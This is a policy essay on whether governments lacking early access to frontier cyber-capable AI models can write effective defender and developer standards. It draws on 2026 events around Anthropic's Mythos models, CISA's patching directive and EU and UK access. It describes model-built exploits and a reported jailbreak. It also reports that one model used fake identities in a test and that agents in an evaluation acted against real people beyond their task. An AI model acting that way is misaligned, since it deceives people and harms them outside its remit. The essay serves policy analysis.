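# Whether governments without early access to frontier AI models can write effective standards against AI-enabled cyber threats

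## What does it mean to write cyber standards without seeing the model?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it had decided not to put on general release because of the model's skill at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

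Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The partners had early access to it, meaning they could use it before any general release. Some governments also got early access to such models during 2026, and others did not. Agencies in both groups were writing rules to protect banks, hospitals and ministries from attackers who would eventually have similar tools. Anthropic expected that it would "not be long" before these abilities spread.

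An agency without access can still read what the developer publishes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives a long technical account of what the model did in Anthropic's own tests. But an outside agency could not test the model on the systems its country depends on, or check the developer's claims for itself.

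The episode was not a one-off. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that by mid-June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public, and that three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards). On 6 October Anthropic began moving the Glasswing members into a larger programme, which has three tiers of access for vetted security professionals and also covers future models.

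### Flaws, exploits and updates

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a computer system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that an attacker could use. Many vulnerabilities are small programming mistakes. Carlini and colleagues describe one that had sat for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program on which nearly every major video service relies. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture, using the number 65,535 to mean "no owner yet". Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, so no slice reaches that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which is numbered 65,535. The program then treats empty space as a neighbouring piece of the picture, writes data outside the memory reserved for it, and crashes.

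An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to attack a system, and many vulnerabilities never yield one. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg mistake would be hard to turn into a functioning exploit. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, was far more serious. The code copied up to 400 bytes of incoming data into a space with room for 96. Mythos Preview found the mistake and, with no human help after the first request, worked out how to use the overflow to add an attacker's key to the list of keys that allow login with full control of the machine.

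This second step, building a complete attack, worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's ability to do this as a primary reason for its limited release. Anthropic's previous best model could find flaws well enough but almost never exploited them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test setup left out some of the browser's usual defences.

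A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. NIST calls an attack that uses one a *zero day attack*. Once the developers learn of the flaw, they release a security update, or patch. The flaw is then an "N-day", which is publicly known but still open on every machine without the update. The patch, which Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug", also helps attackers, because the changed lines of code show where the mistake was.

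The time to exploit is the time between the release of an update and the first working exploit for the flaw it fixes. Defenders have roughly that long to act safely. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked out 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Such work had previously taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

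A tool that finds software flaws quickly can help a company fix its code before anyone attacks it, but it can also help criminals find flaws to exploit. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though they allow that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. They compare the situation to the arrival of fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers raised similar fears when they were new, and defenders now depend on them.

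Defenders have more steps to get through than attackers. Someone must confirm the flaw, write the fix, ship it and get it installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. When Anthropic made its announcement, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws its researchers had found. A report by senior security specialists, covered in CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos*, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. The load was visible by July, when Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in a single month, a record according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, worked with the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on *Harnessing frontier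 AI for cyber defence*, which sets out how defenders could use the same AI abilities.

### Two families of standard

Governments can issue defender standards, which are rules or guidelines that tell organisations how to protect themselves, or they can tell AI companies how to behave. On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a defender standard called Binding Operational Directive 26-04. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time defenders have between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The directive sorts vulnerabilities by four criteria, listed in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*: whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether an attacker could automate the whole exploit, whether the exploit would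 give the attacker control of the system, and whether attackers are already using the flaw. If all four apply, a federal agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether an intruder got in first.

A developer standard tells AI companies how to test, safeguard or release their models. The most detailed example is the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that a company that has signed the code must finish a full assessment of a powerful model's risks two weeks before putting it on the EU market, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Anthropic has signed the code. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of the most powerful models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover under the Act.

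Writing a standard for defenders requires knowing what attackers can do and how fast, while writing one for developers mainly requires knowing how dangerous a given model is and whether its safeguards hold.

Standards also differ in how binding they are. Legislatures write binding law, as the EU and California did. California's statute requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Cyber agencies can sometimes bind other parts of government. CISA's directive, for example, covers only federal civilian agencies. Its 2021 predecessor was also binding, but agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

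Voluntary standards come mostly from standards institutes such as NIST and certification schemes such as the UK's Cyber Essentials. Guidance is advice, which is looser than a voluntary standard. Cyber agencies published a lot of it in 2026, often within days of a new model's release.

Advice and directives can still affect organisations they do not formally bind. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that Ofcom expected them to follow the NCSC's advice on frontier AI, which makes that advice closer to a requirement. CISA's directive does not apply to contractors, but according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA told agencies to review their contracts with suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, then gave cloud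 companies until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules. A mistake in a document meant for a few agencies can therefore end up binding a whole industry.

Financial regulators have this kind of leverage over banks. After the Mythos announcement, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve urgently met with the heads of the country's largest financial institutions. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* reports concern among experts that central banks and financial regulators are well behind the firms they supervise in adopting AI, which leaves them badly placed to judge the risk.

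### When is a standard effective?

Early access to a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to write a good standard. An effective standard has to pass four tests, and CISA's directive shows what each involves.

An effective standard must address the real threat. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop's readers that AI tools have succeeded largely in places defenders stopped looking at a decade ago, such as forgotten firmware and routers whose makers have gone out of business. A deadline for installing updates would not protect those routers, because their makers no longer exist to issue any.

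A standard's numbers and thresholds must be about right. A three-day deadline is far shorter than the weeks agencies had before, but Mythos Preview turned a known Linux flaw into an exploit in a day or less. That exploit did, however, need a setting that is turned off on most well-secured machines.

A standard works only if organisations can comply with it. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to Verizon figures reported by CyberScoop. CISA has tried to make its three-day rule manageable by giving agencies longer to fix other flaws. At one large agency it studied, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day rule and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, still expects three-day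 deadlines to be frequent and doubts that a hundred-odd agencies can meet them. According to ExecutiveGov, he also said that agencies had done better under slightly longer deadlines, because very short ones overwhelm IT teams and muddle their priorities. Agencies have 180 days from June, until 7 December, to meet the new timelines, so there is no record yet of whether they can.

A standard must also be revised before it becomes outdated. In April, the UK ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis cited an AI Security Institute estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). At that rate, capabilities would double six times during a two-year revision cycle. CISA replaced directives from 2019 and 2021 with a new one, and plans to update the accompanying instructions on a rolling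 basis.

The second and third tests can conflict, since a deadline short enough for the threat may be too short for the people who have to meet it. Access to a model could help a government judge how short the deadline needs to be, but it would reveal little about how many administrators a ministry employs.

### Two views

Many people believe that nobody can regulate a capability they have not examined. Members of the European Parliament made this argument after the EU was largely left out of the discussions about Mythos. Sandro Gozi, a French member, said in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that "Europe cannot depend on private companies or decisions taken outside Europe" to understand its own weak points. Elly Rostoum wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis that Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator" because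 it set the terms of access and disclosure. The company had also promised recommendations that might include standards for regulated industries.

A problem of evidence underlies the complaint about sovereignty. Carlini and colleagues could give details of only a small fraction of their findings, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and they conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published digital fingerprints of the withheld documents, which will later prove that Anthropic had the files in April but, as the researchers acknowledge, prove nothing about what the files contain. Outsiders had to either trust a company with a product to sell or discount a warning that might be correct. Reading about a flaw is also a poor substitute for trying to exploit it. The researchers say they might at first have judged the FreeBSD flaw harmless, because a common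 defence normally stops that kind of overflow. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the defence was missing there.

The opposing view is that sound defence is the same whether or not attackers use AI. Kendall and Jarvis told British business leaders that the steps to take against AI-driven threats are "the same cyber hygiene measures" as for traditional ones: board attention, up-to-date software, strong passwords and backups. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, says that the best line of defence "remains effective security controls". Anthropic's advice to defenders without Mythos Preview was also mostly familiar, with faster installation of updates high on the list.

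Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, goes further and argues that whether the model was as capable as advertised does not matter for safety. Thallam attributes the year's widely reported testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments and writes that years-old security standards would have prevented them. This is good evidence that people neglect old standards but weaker evidence that those standards are enough, since the failures took place inside AI companies and not at a hospital or a water utility under attack.

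Citing the British ministers for this view is awkward because they had their own institute's test results for Mythos Preview when they wrote. On the same day, 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) described what frontier models could "reportedly" do. If the right advice is the same with or without access to the model, the tests did not change the ministers' advice, but they may have needed the tests to know that.

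The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. The second view is most convincing about which measures to take, though Carlini and colleagues expect some change even there. They say defences that work by making an attack tedious may weaken against a model that does not tire, while hard barriers should keep their value. They published that finding, so an agency can use it without access to the model. Quantities, such as deadlines, are harder to set without access. Kendall and Jarvis gave no deadline for installing updates, but CISA gave three days and needed some basis for that figure.

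## Which governments had early access in 2026?

Officials and reporters used the word "access" loosely in 2026. A developer can brief an agency on what a model does, or offer access before the two sides have agreed terms. An agency has working access only when its own staff can run the model, and that access is early only while the general public can't use the model. Months could pass between stages. CISA received a briefing on Mythos Preview in early April and could use the model in June. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had an offer at the end of May and was testing a model in September.

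Access also varied by model, and an agency could have one model without the next. In June Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two versions. Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations, and Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions, was for everyone. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again for vetted organisations only.

### The United States

Anthropic was already briefing CISA and the Commerce Department when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to a company official quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The official would not say whether the company had briefed the Pentagon. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in dispute since February, when the company refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label US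 officials had previously used only for foreign firms suspected of helping spies. A judge blocked the declaration in March, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), but the case continued.

Despite the dispute, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping agency, was using Mythos Preview by 19 April, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, was reportedly testing it as well. CISA was not testing it, according to two sources in a second Axios *Scoop*, published on 21 April. Banks and power companies often look to CISA for advice on which security problems to tackle first, but at that point it knew about the model only from what Anthropic had told it.

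CISA was poorly placed to push for more. It had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 posts, about a quarter of the remaining workforce. The agency had no permanent director, and nobody had replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Nick Andersen, the acting director, joined the White House's early calls with technology companies about the new models, but one source told Axios that he had little influence on the process, and another said the agency was present without being a real participant.

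This weakness may not explain CISA's lack of access, and Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed it down. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was also holding talks. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported progress between Anthropic and the White House in mid-April and none with the Pentagon. The NSA got the model while its parent department, the Pentagon, was fighting Anthropic in court, so the dispute alone cannot explain CISA's wait. Most likely, a weakened CISA was waiting on a slow White House, though the evidence for this is circumstantial and comes mostly from anonymous sources. CISA's decline may be reversing, since Andersen told employees in the spring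 that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles.

The White House was still slow in June. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that technology chiefs at federal agencies were complaining that it had given them no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it. A day later, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether CISA should scan federal networks with the model. On 17 June, a US official quoted in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) said CISA's full access had begun about a week earlier, roughly nine weeks after the briefing, so the decision must have come at almost the same time as Kelley's report. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross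 runs, had still set no clear parameters for how CISA should use the model.

CISA issued its patching directive on 10 June. A directive of that kind takes longer than a few days to write, so CISA's staff almost certainly settled on the three-day deadline before they had used Mythos Preview. They may have had help from the April briefing, Anthropic's published tests or colleagues at CAISI and the NSA. But the agency that issued the year's best-known American standard for defenders had about as much hands-on experience with the model as agencies abroad.

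By early July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests the security of other agencies, was using Mythos to scan government code for flaws. Two people told Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that the audits had already found many vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how serious they were. These audits protect federal systems, but they do not directly measure the time to exploit, on which a patching deadline depends.

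### The export-control directive of June

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive required it to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. Its other models stayed available.

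The government's letter gave no details of the security concern or the evidence for it. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had just lost its newest products.

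The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Fable 5 and tested its safeguards before the launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours testing, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. The US government still ordered the model offline, even though it had taken part in the testing. Hands-on testing can show how hard a model's safeguards are to break, but officials still have to decide how much risk is too much, and in June they had no agreed threshold.

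The directive also affected American agencies. Officials told some NSA analysts on 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos, according to a source in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, lost the model because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. A second source thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under other arrangements. CISA, a civilian agency, had Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover, so for a few weeks it may have had better access than parts of the NSA.

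The same episode shows how results can be distorted when people with access relay them to people without it. Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The remark spread widely after The Economist cited it. The magazine's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorised exercise on internal networks. An outside agency that relied on Warner's account would have had a poor basis for a standard.

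The government eased the ban in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). According to Kutler and Weldon (2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*), Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, subject to negotiated conditions, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

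The restrictions that remained after the eighteen-day ban mattered more to Europe than the ban itself. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Fable 5 returned to the general public, but Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

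### The European Union

European officials asked for access to Mythos in April and May but did not get it. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, held talks with Anthropic. On 6 May the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to a European Parliament committee that the talks had not produced access, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The committee had invited Anthropic to the hearing, but the company declined, reportedly because of the short notice. That month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, asking for ENISA to get access to the model.

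The officials at the hearing were calmer than the politicians. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the committee that companies were already successfully using less capable AI models to find and fix their own flaws. Despina Spanou of the Commission urged EU countries to finish implementing existing cybersecurity law. Both were defending a position they had not chosen, but their point is fair, since the lack of Mythos did not stop anyone from doing this work.

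On 11 May Politico reported that OpenAI was in talks to give the Commission a new model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to offer it. At that stage OpenAI had only offered access, although the headline of LaCasse's article described the company as granting it. ENISA did later receive an OpenAI cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as the Commission confirmed to Newman (2026) for *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

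Over the weekend before 1 June, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on a secure way for ENISA to use the model, a source told Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and an ENISA source said the agency's access was not yet confirmed. The export-control directive followed less than two weeks later.

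On 10 September, about 22 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. For the first seven or eight weeks there was no offer of access, which was mainly Anthropic's decision because it chose its partners. For the remaining fourteen or so there was an offer, but no agreement that both sides could carry out. During that time, negotiators argued over the nature and scope of ENISA's access, while the US government first banned foreign use of Mythos 5 and then let only approved American organisations have it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this later delay was due to the negotiations and how much to the US government.

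By comparison, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This was not early access, since the model was already out, but it shows that ENISA could take on a powerful model quickly, which counts against the idea that ENISA itself was the main obstacle. It does not show that Anthropic could have moved as fast, because there were fewer reasons for caution about who could use a model that had already been released.

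ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it does not have Mythos 5.1. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration the agency is testing, and The Next Web points out that different versions can give different results. By September, the public had also been using Fable 5, the restricted version of the same model, for more than two months. ENISA's advantage over an ordinary customer was that it could test the model with fewer safeguards. That is still useful because an attacker could get hold of a similar model without safeguards.

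Staffing may be the next constraint. Some officials at the AI Office told Politico in April that it was too small to handle a major crisis, and The Next Web reports that the office's team had 36 people when enforcement of the AI Act's rules for powerful models began in August. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for regular access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform they expect to finish by the end of 2026. The platform would spare the EU from negotiating security arrangements from scratch for each new model, but a foreign government could still refuse to release one.

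### The United Kingdom

AISI began the year in a much stronger position. It was one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, and British ministers could use its results by 15 April. It helped test Fable 5 before launch. In July it published findings on Mythos 5, which had used fake identities during one of its cyber tests, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

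Then Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic gave no reason at the time and did not connect the decision with the July findings. The events of the following weeks make another explanation more likely than retaliation against a critic, which the headlines might have suggested.

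On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the request as covering the new releases. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had been slow to guide CISA. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

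A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This seems inconsistent with events in June, when AISI was testing Fable 5 in the weeks before its release. Perhaps the US government also went first then, and there was still time for the British tests, but there was not enough time in September. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 fits the official's account better, because the company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access beyond American organisations.

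The request affected the models differently. AISI could use Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models like any other customer, but only once they were on sale and without the special versions that developers often give testers. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale, so AISI had no other way to get it.

In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its evaluation work. If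 Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 before 1 September, the institute could not have run its highest-risk cyber evaluations on it straight away. Lack of access was therefore not the only limit on what Britain could learn in September, though there is no sign that the pause influenced Anthropic or the White House.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the US-first request and that American developers could again give AISI models before release. Neither company nor the president's representatives responded when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The report concerns what developers may do, not whether they have resumed doing it.

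Britain's position remains fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) noted in November that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. The September episode suggests that it also depends on the US government's goodwill.

### Other governments

Public information about other governments is sparse. Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June, according to Defense One, and to about 200 by September, when they included NATO. But many of these are companies, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and a company's membership does not give its government access. Government access does not always extend to a country's companies either. At the end of May, when AISI had been working with Mythos for more than a month, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey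 said that British banks had not yet worked out how to get it. The cautious wording of an April advisory from Singapore's cyber agency suggests that the agency had not tested a frontier model itself by then, but this is weak evidence and does not cover later months.

### What held access up

The table gives the earliest date each agency is known to have had a model, though the agency may have received it earlier.

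| Agency | Model | Working access | Main obstacle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos Preview | By 19 April | None known | Axios |
| CISA | Mythos Preview | About 10 June | White House delay, probably made worse by CISA's own weakness | Defense One |
| AISI | Fable 5 | In the weeks before its June release | None known | Anthropic |
| AISI | Mythos 5.1 | Not before release | Probably the US government | Stan |
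| ENISA | Mythos 5 | By 10 September | Anthropic's choice of partners, then security terms and US controls | Techzine |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | About a week after release | None known | The Next Web |

Before June, foreign agencies' access depended mostly on which partners the developer chose. From June the US government had a large say, and by July it required developers to get its approval for their lists of partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An agency can address some of these obstacles by hiring staff, building a secure place to test models and keeping on good terms with developers. AISI had done all three and still lost access in September, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its work.

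An agency abroad that writes standards therefore cannot count on access to the next model, even if it tested the last one. A rule that needs fresh test results at every revision is risky, because the results may stop arriving just when a new model makes them most valuable. CISA's experience gives some reason for optimism, since it wrote a detailed directive with little or no hands-on use of Mythos Preview. Its three-day deadline may have been a good estimate or a lucky one, depending on which parts of the directive required knowledge of the model.

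## Which parts of a standard depend on what the model can do?

Most cybersecurity standards combine several kinds of rule. Baseline controls are general protections, such as limits on who can log in to which systems, logs of network activity, and barriers between parts of a network. Numerical parameters include deadlines for installing updates. A scope threshold determines which systems or AI models a standard covers, and test procedures set out how to check them. Required safeguards, such as a filter that stops a model from writing exploits, protect against particular dangers. If a standard's writers learned exactly what the newest model could do, they would need to rewrite some of these parts but would hardly change others.

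### Baseline controls

Baseline controls for defenders would change least. Mandiant, a Google-owned company, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating break-ins in 2025. Its report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), found that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of cases and by deceiving someone over the phone in another 11%.

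These cases predate Mythos Preview, so exploits may account for a larger share in future. But baseline controls mostly limit what intruders can do after they get in, however they did it. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from an organisation's main login system, which makes it harder for an intruder with a stolen administrator account to destroy them. That advice is equally good if an AI model wrote the exploit. The most likely exceptions are defences that work by making an attack tedious, which Carlini and colleagues expect to weaken.

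Some numbers in a standard, such as how long to keep logs, depend little on what AI can do. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. Attackers using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that runs on network equipment, have stayed in victims' systems for nearly 400 days, so the record of how they got in was gone by the time anyone noticed them. Standards writers can set a better retention period by studying past break-ins, and testing a new model would add little.

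### Deadlines and priorities

A patch deadline depends much more on the model, because it is only useful if it is short compared with the time attackers need to exploit the flaw. In 2020, Mandiant studied 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after the patch came out, and 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches. The model wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, and the first took just under an hour. It produced another eight from 21 Windows patches, without source code, at an average cost of about $2,000. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices. A deadline that assumes exploits take a month to develop would be far too long if attackers could write them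 as quickly as the model did.

Anthropic published these results on 8 June, probably too late to influence CISA's three-day deadline.

The model's abilities also affect how a standard ranks flaws. Deadlines under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) depend partly on whether an attacker could automate the whole exploit, and CISA publishes an answer for each catalogued flaw. The right answers can change with each new model, even if the rule's wording stays the same for years. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw it patches, and it had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ratings assume human attackers. Triggering a flaw is only part of an exploit, so most of the ratings could still be right, but an agency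 that relied on them could not tell which.

### Scope, tests and safeguards

The scope of a defender standard depends mostly on which organisations it binds and which of their machines face the public internet. The owners can check this themselves. The writer of a developer standard has to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, which requires knowing what models can do. The US government, for example, uses a classified threshold of cyber ability. A writer who has to guess the threshold may set it so low that it burdens companies whose models pose little danger, or so high that it misses dangerous models.

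In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) judged how specific a rule could be for each of nine safety practices for AI developers. They thought rules about capability thresholds and model testing should stay abstract for now, because the science was young and companies held most of the relevant knowledge. Testing bodies have gained two years of experience since then, so this judgement may be somewhat out of date.

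A model's measured ability depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the tools, instructions and extra training that testers use to get its best performance. The best methods can differ from one model to the next, and the developer's staff usually know them best. In *Aftershock* (2026), for example, an AI agent attacked Android phones through known Linux flaws. It produced 17 verified exploits, but used up its budget without success on three flaws for which other people had already published exploits. A standard that fixed the budget and instructions in advance could therefore pass a model that would fail with a larger budget or better instructions.

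Rules about safeguards have the same difficulty. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who may use it. Which of these is enough depends on how much harm the model could do and how easily people can bypass the safeguards. Schuett and colleagues would rather have standards bodies set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, than prescribe the method.

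The table sets out how much each part would change if the writer learned the model's true abilities. These are rough judgements.

| Part | Defender standard | Developer standard |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controls | Little: they limit damage from any intruder | Some: a more capable model needs better protection from theft |
| Numerical parameters | Much for patch deadlines, little for log retention | Much for limits on ability or jailbreak success, little for reporting deadlines |
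| Scope threshold | Little: it depends on organisations and their networks | Much: it depends on which models are dangerous |
| Test procedures | Some: a model may find flaws that current scans miss | Much: good tests have to draw out the model's full ability |
| Required safeguards | Some: tedious obstacles may need replacing | Much: their strength has to match the danger |

Standards for developers depend more on what the model can do than standards for defenders do, because they regulate the model itself. A hospital's security depends on its staff, equipment and suppliers, which an agency can study without ever using a frontier model. Patch deadlines are an important exception for defenders, because they do depend on what models can do. Reporting rules are an exception for developers. Schuett and colleagues think these can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments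 need to know.

A government without access therefore has good reason to start with reporting rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive, since those rules are one way to get the evidence.

### Setting a goal instead of a method

Someone writing a standard without knowing the right method can set a goal and leave the method to others. Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes rules about means, which require a particular action, from rules about ends, which require a result. Prescriptive rules, such as an order to put up a warning sign in certain colours, are rules about means. A performance-based rule sets a specific result and lets the company decide how to reach it.

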